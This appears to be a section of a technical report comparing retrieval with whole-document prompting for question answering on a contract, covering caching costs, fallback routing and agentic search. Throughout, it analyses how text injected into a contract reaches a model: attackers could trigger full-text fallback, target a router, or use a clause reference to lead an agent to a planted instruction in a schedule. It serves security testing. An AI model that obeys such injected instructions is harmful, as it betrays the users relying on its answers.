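Caching can make it cheaper to send a whole document than to send retrieved passages. The model has to process the document before it can answer the first question about it. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider can reuse the stored result of that work and charge less for those tokens. Retrieved passages benefit less because they usually change with the question.

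Suppose cached tokens cost a fraction r of the normal price. For n questions about a document of D tokens, with R retrieved tokens per question, the document text costs the equivalent of

whole text: D × (1 + (n − 1) × r) full-price tokens,

retrieval: n × R full-price tokens.

For the contract, D is 12,000 and R is 2,560. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price (an assumed rate), each repeated reading costs as much as 1,200 new tokens, less than half the price of the five chunks. Sending the whole text then becomes cheaper overall from the eighth question. If r is above 2,560/12,000, or about 0.21, the whole text never becomes cheaper. The calculation also assumes that the questions come before the provider deletes the cache, and any charge for storing the text would delay break-even.

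Hamilton and colleagues put the manuals in the same order every time, which is ideal for caching. But their costs match the full price for every token, so the ratio of 26 includes no caching discount. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, as assumed here, sending the whole text would cost about 2.7 times as much as retrieval after the first question.

Caching doesn't affect what the model reads. The supplier's injected text is part of the cached contract, and every question delivers it again.

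People waiting for an answer may care more about speed than cost. In the workshop study, the median response took 2.8 seconds with the whole text and 4.0 with retrieval by meaning, although the averages did not differ significantly. *Beyond the Context Window* (Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues, 2026) reports 48.5 seconds for the whole text and 1.2 for retrieval in other tests with long inputs. Those tests used a different model for each method, so the amount of text may not explain the whole gap.

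### Reading the full text when retrieval fails

The cheapest combination uses retrieval for every question and reads the full text only when retrieval doesn't seem to have worked. Self-Route leaves that decision to the model, which reports whether the retrieved passages are enough. In the LaRA tests, this raised the largest Qwen model's score only slightly, from 3.32 to 3.39, even though the model read the full text for 41% of the questions. Always reading the full text scored 3.46. Self-Route made the smallest model worse because that model handled full texts badly.

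Chen and colleagues propose choosing between retrieval and the full text before searching. A model is given the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short extract from its beginning, then reasons about which method suits the task. When Qwen3 235B made this decision for itself, it scored 3.47, as good as always reading the full text, while doing so for only 29% of the questions. The largest improvement over Self-Route was on questions that test whether a model invents answers. If the document doesn't contain the answer, retrieval is bound to fail, and a system that turns to the full text after every failure will pay to process it and may still find nothing.

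Olufadewa and colleagues use the model's uncertainty instead. Their system first sends questions that clearly need the whole document straight to the full text. For the rest, it starts an answer from the retrieved chunks and calculates the average entropy of the first 30 tokens,

H = −(1/m) × Σₜ Σ_w Pₜ(w) log Pₜ(w),

where m is 30 and Pₜ(w) is the probability that the model gives to word or word part w at position t. The value is zero if the model is certain of every token and rises as it spreads its probabilities over more alternatives. Above 1.2, the system discards the answer and reads the full text.

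On questions from LongBench v2, this system was right 56.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for the full text and 41.2% for retrieval. It read the full text for 18.2% of questions across the study and cut the average cost from $0.082 to $0.024. These figures are hard to reconcile, because gaining 15.7 points from 18.2% of the questions would require the full-text reading to turn a wrong answer into a right one in about 86% of those cases, and the full-text system was right on only 58% of all questions. The fallback also switched from Llama 4 Maverick to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gain can't be credited to the extra text alone. The study is better evidence that the method saves money than that it preserves accuracy.

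These studies measured accuracy and cost on ordinary documents. What happens to injected text has to be worked out from the design, and the figures that follow are calculations, not measurements. Suppose a blind search for five chunks of the contract delivers the intact passage 13% of the time, as before, and the system then reads the full text for a share f of the questions, independently of what the first search found. The chance that the passage reaches the model at least once is

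0.13 + 0.87 × f.

At the fallback rates in the LaRA table, about 25% to 41%, the overall rate is 35% to 49%. Testers who examined only the retrieval step would report 13%.

The attack success rate could rise much further if the model's defence fails on long inputs. Liu and colleagues reported that attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time with part of a paper and 78% with the full paper. If those rates applied here, a test of the retrieval step would measure a success rate of 0.13 × 0.02, or about 0.3%, but the complete system, with a fallback on 30% of questions, would have a rate of about 24%.

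The assumption of independence probably makes the system look safer than it is, because an attacker may be able to trigger the fallback. With Self-Route, a short sentence saying that the extracts are incomplete and the full contract is needed might trigger it. That sentence would fit in a chunk and look harmless to a detector, and the longer instruction could be anywhere in the document. With the entropy rule, contradictory figures might have the same effect. Olufadewa and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers with high entropy and traced 67 to a top-ranked chunk that was on the right subject but factually contradictory. In the method that decides before the search, the attacker could target the router directly, because the router reads the opening of the document.

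A security test therefore has to include questions that retrieval can't answer. If testers ask only about facts that the search finds easily, the fallback may never run. Even a mix of questions will trigger it in only some attempts, so it's quicker to test the fallback by forcing it in a separate set of runs.

*Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a system that gives the model one group of retrieved pages at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and stops when the model finds enough to answer. On average, it used less than half as many tokens as reading all the retrieved pages at once, and it was at least as accurate. If the model has already answered, it never receives injected passages in later groups. But a forged page that ranks in the first group can end the search before the model sees any page that contradicts it.

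### Searching first, then opening the document

A system can use search only to find the relevant place in a document, then open the complete section or file, much as a person who finds a relevant line in a contract usually reads the clause around it. This gives the model the definitions and exceptions that a chunk may lack.

*Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) tested agents that used an outline of a document and could open whole sections. They were 3% to 23% more accurate than the study's other agents, which searched for keywords or similar chunks, and their costs were lower by a factor of 1.3 to 2. Giving the outline to those other agents improved them too, so part of the gain came from the outline itself.

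In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark for business use, agents also did better with access to the original files. They did 27% worse on average with an ordinary vector search than with tools that let them search and open files. Adding a description of its context to each chunk improved vector search by 21%. Letting agents use file search as well improved results by a further 15%, to about the same level as file search alone.

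Opening the whole document largely removes the protection that chunks provide against injected text. Even if the manager asks only about delivery dates, a system that opens the contract gives the model the whole instruction injected into the liability clause. The attacker no longer needs the injected text to match the question, because a match on any genuine clause brings in the whole contract. In an index of ten thousand contracts, the search still has to select that contract, but once it does, the risk is the same as in whole-context processing.

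An agent that opens only some sections of a document is less likely to read an injected passage than one that opens the whole document. If the contract has 20 sections of 600 tokens and the agent opens three at random, it will open the injected section 15% of the time, close to the 13% for five chunks. But every question about liability will lead the agent to open that section and read the whole passage, unless the passage crosses a section boundary.

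### Agents that keep searching

An agent can search, read the results, and use them to search again. This suits questions like the one about the liability cap in euros, where clause 14 refers to charges listed in Schedule 3.

*AgenticRAG* (2026) tested this on long financial filings. The agent answered 92% of the questions correctly, close to the 94% the model achieved when it received exactly the right evidence. It used an average of 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search and nearly ten times the length of the contract. Reading a 30-page document in full may therefore use fewer tokens than letting an agent search it. An agent saves tokens when documents are too long to read in full for every question.

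Repeated searching also demands more of the model. Yu and colleagues tested three 7B models that other teams had trained to search repeatedly. All scored about 28% on LongBench v2, below the 34.6% that Qwen3 8B reached with a single search, although the underlying models differ. However, training can make up for a model's small size. In *MEMENTO* (2026), an 8B model trained to answer questions about whole books got 67.8% right and cost less than a ninth as much to run as GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model that got 69.3% right in the same system.

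*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared keyword and vector search in several agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, on 116 questions about past conversations. Keyword search was generally more accurate, but the scores also depended heavily on the agent system and on how it presented the search results. A result for one agent, whether about accuracy or security, may therefore not apply to another that uses the same model and documents.

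An attacker can use one passage to lead an agent to another, because the agent's later steps depend on what it has already read. For example, a line in a contract's liability clause might refer the agent to Schedule 9 for the binding definition of liability. Contracts are full of such references, so there is little reason for a detector or a careful model to treat this one as suspicious. An agent that follows it will read the longer instruction that the attacker has put in Schedule 9. A test that indexes only the instruction and runs one search would miss this route.

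Agents also make test results less repeatable than a fixed search does, because an agent may choose different steps on each run. Testers should therefore repeat each question and save every passage the agent opens. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) describes a design that makes this easier. Its agent works through one very long document using operations that always return the same result for the same request, so the log of its steps is a complete record of what it looked up. Testers can use such a log to see whether the injected text arrived in the first search, in a later one, or only when the agent opened the full document.
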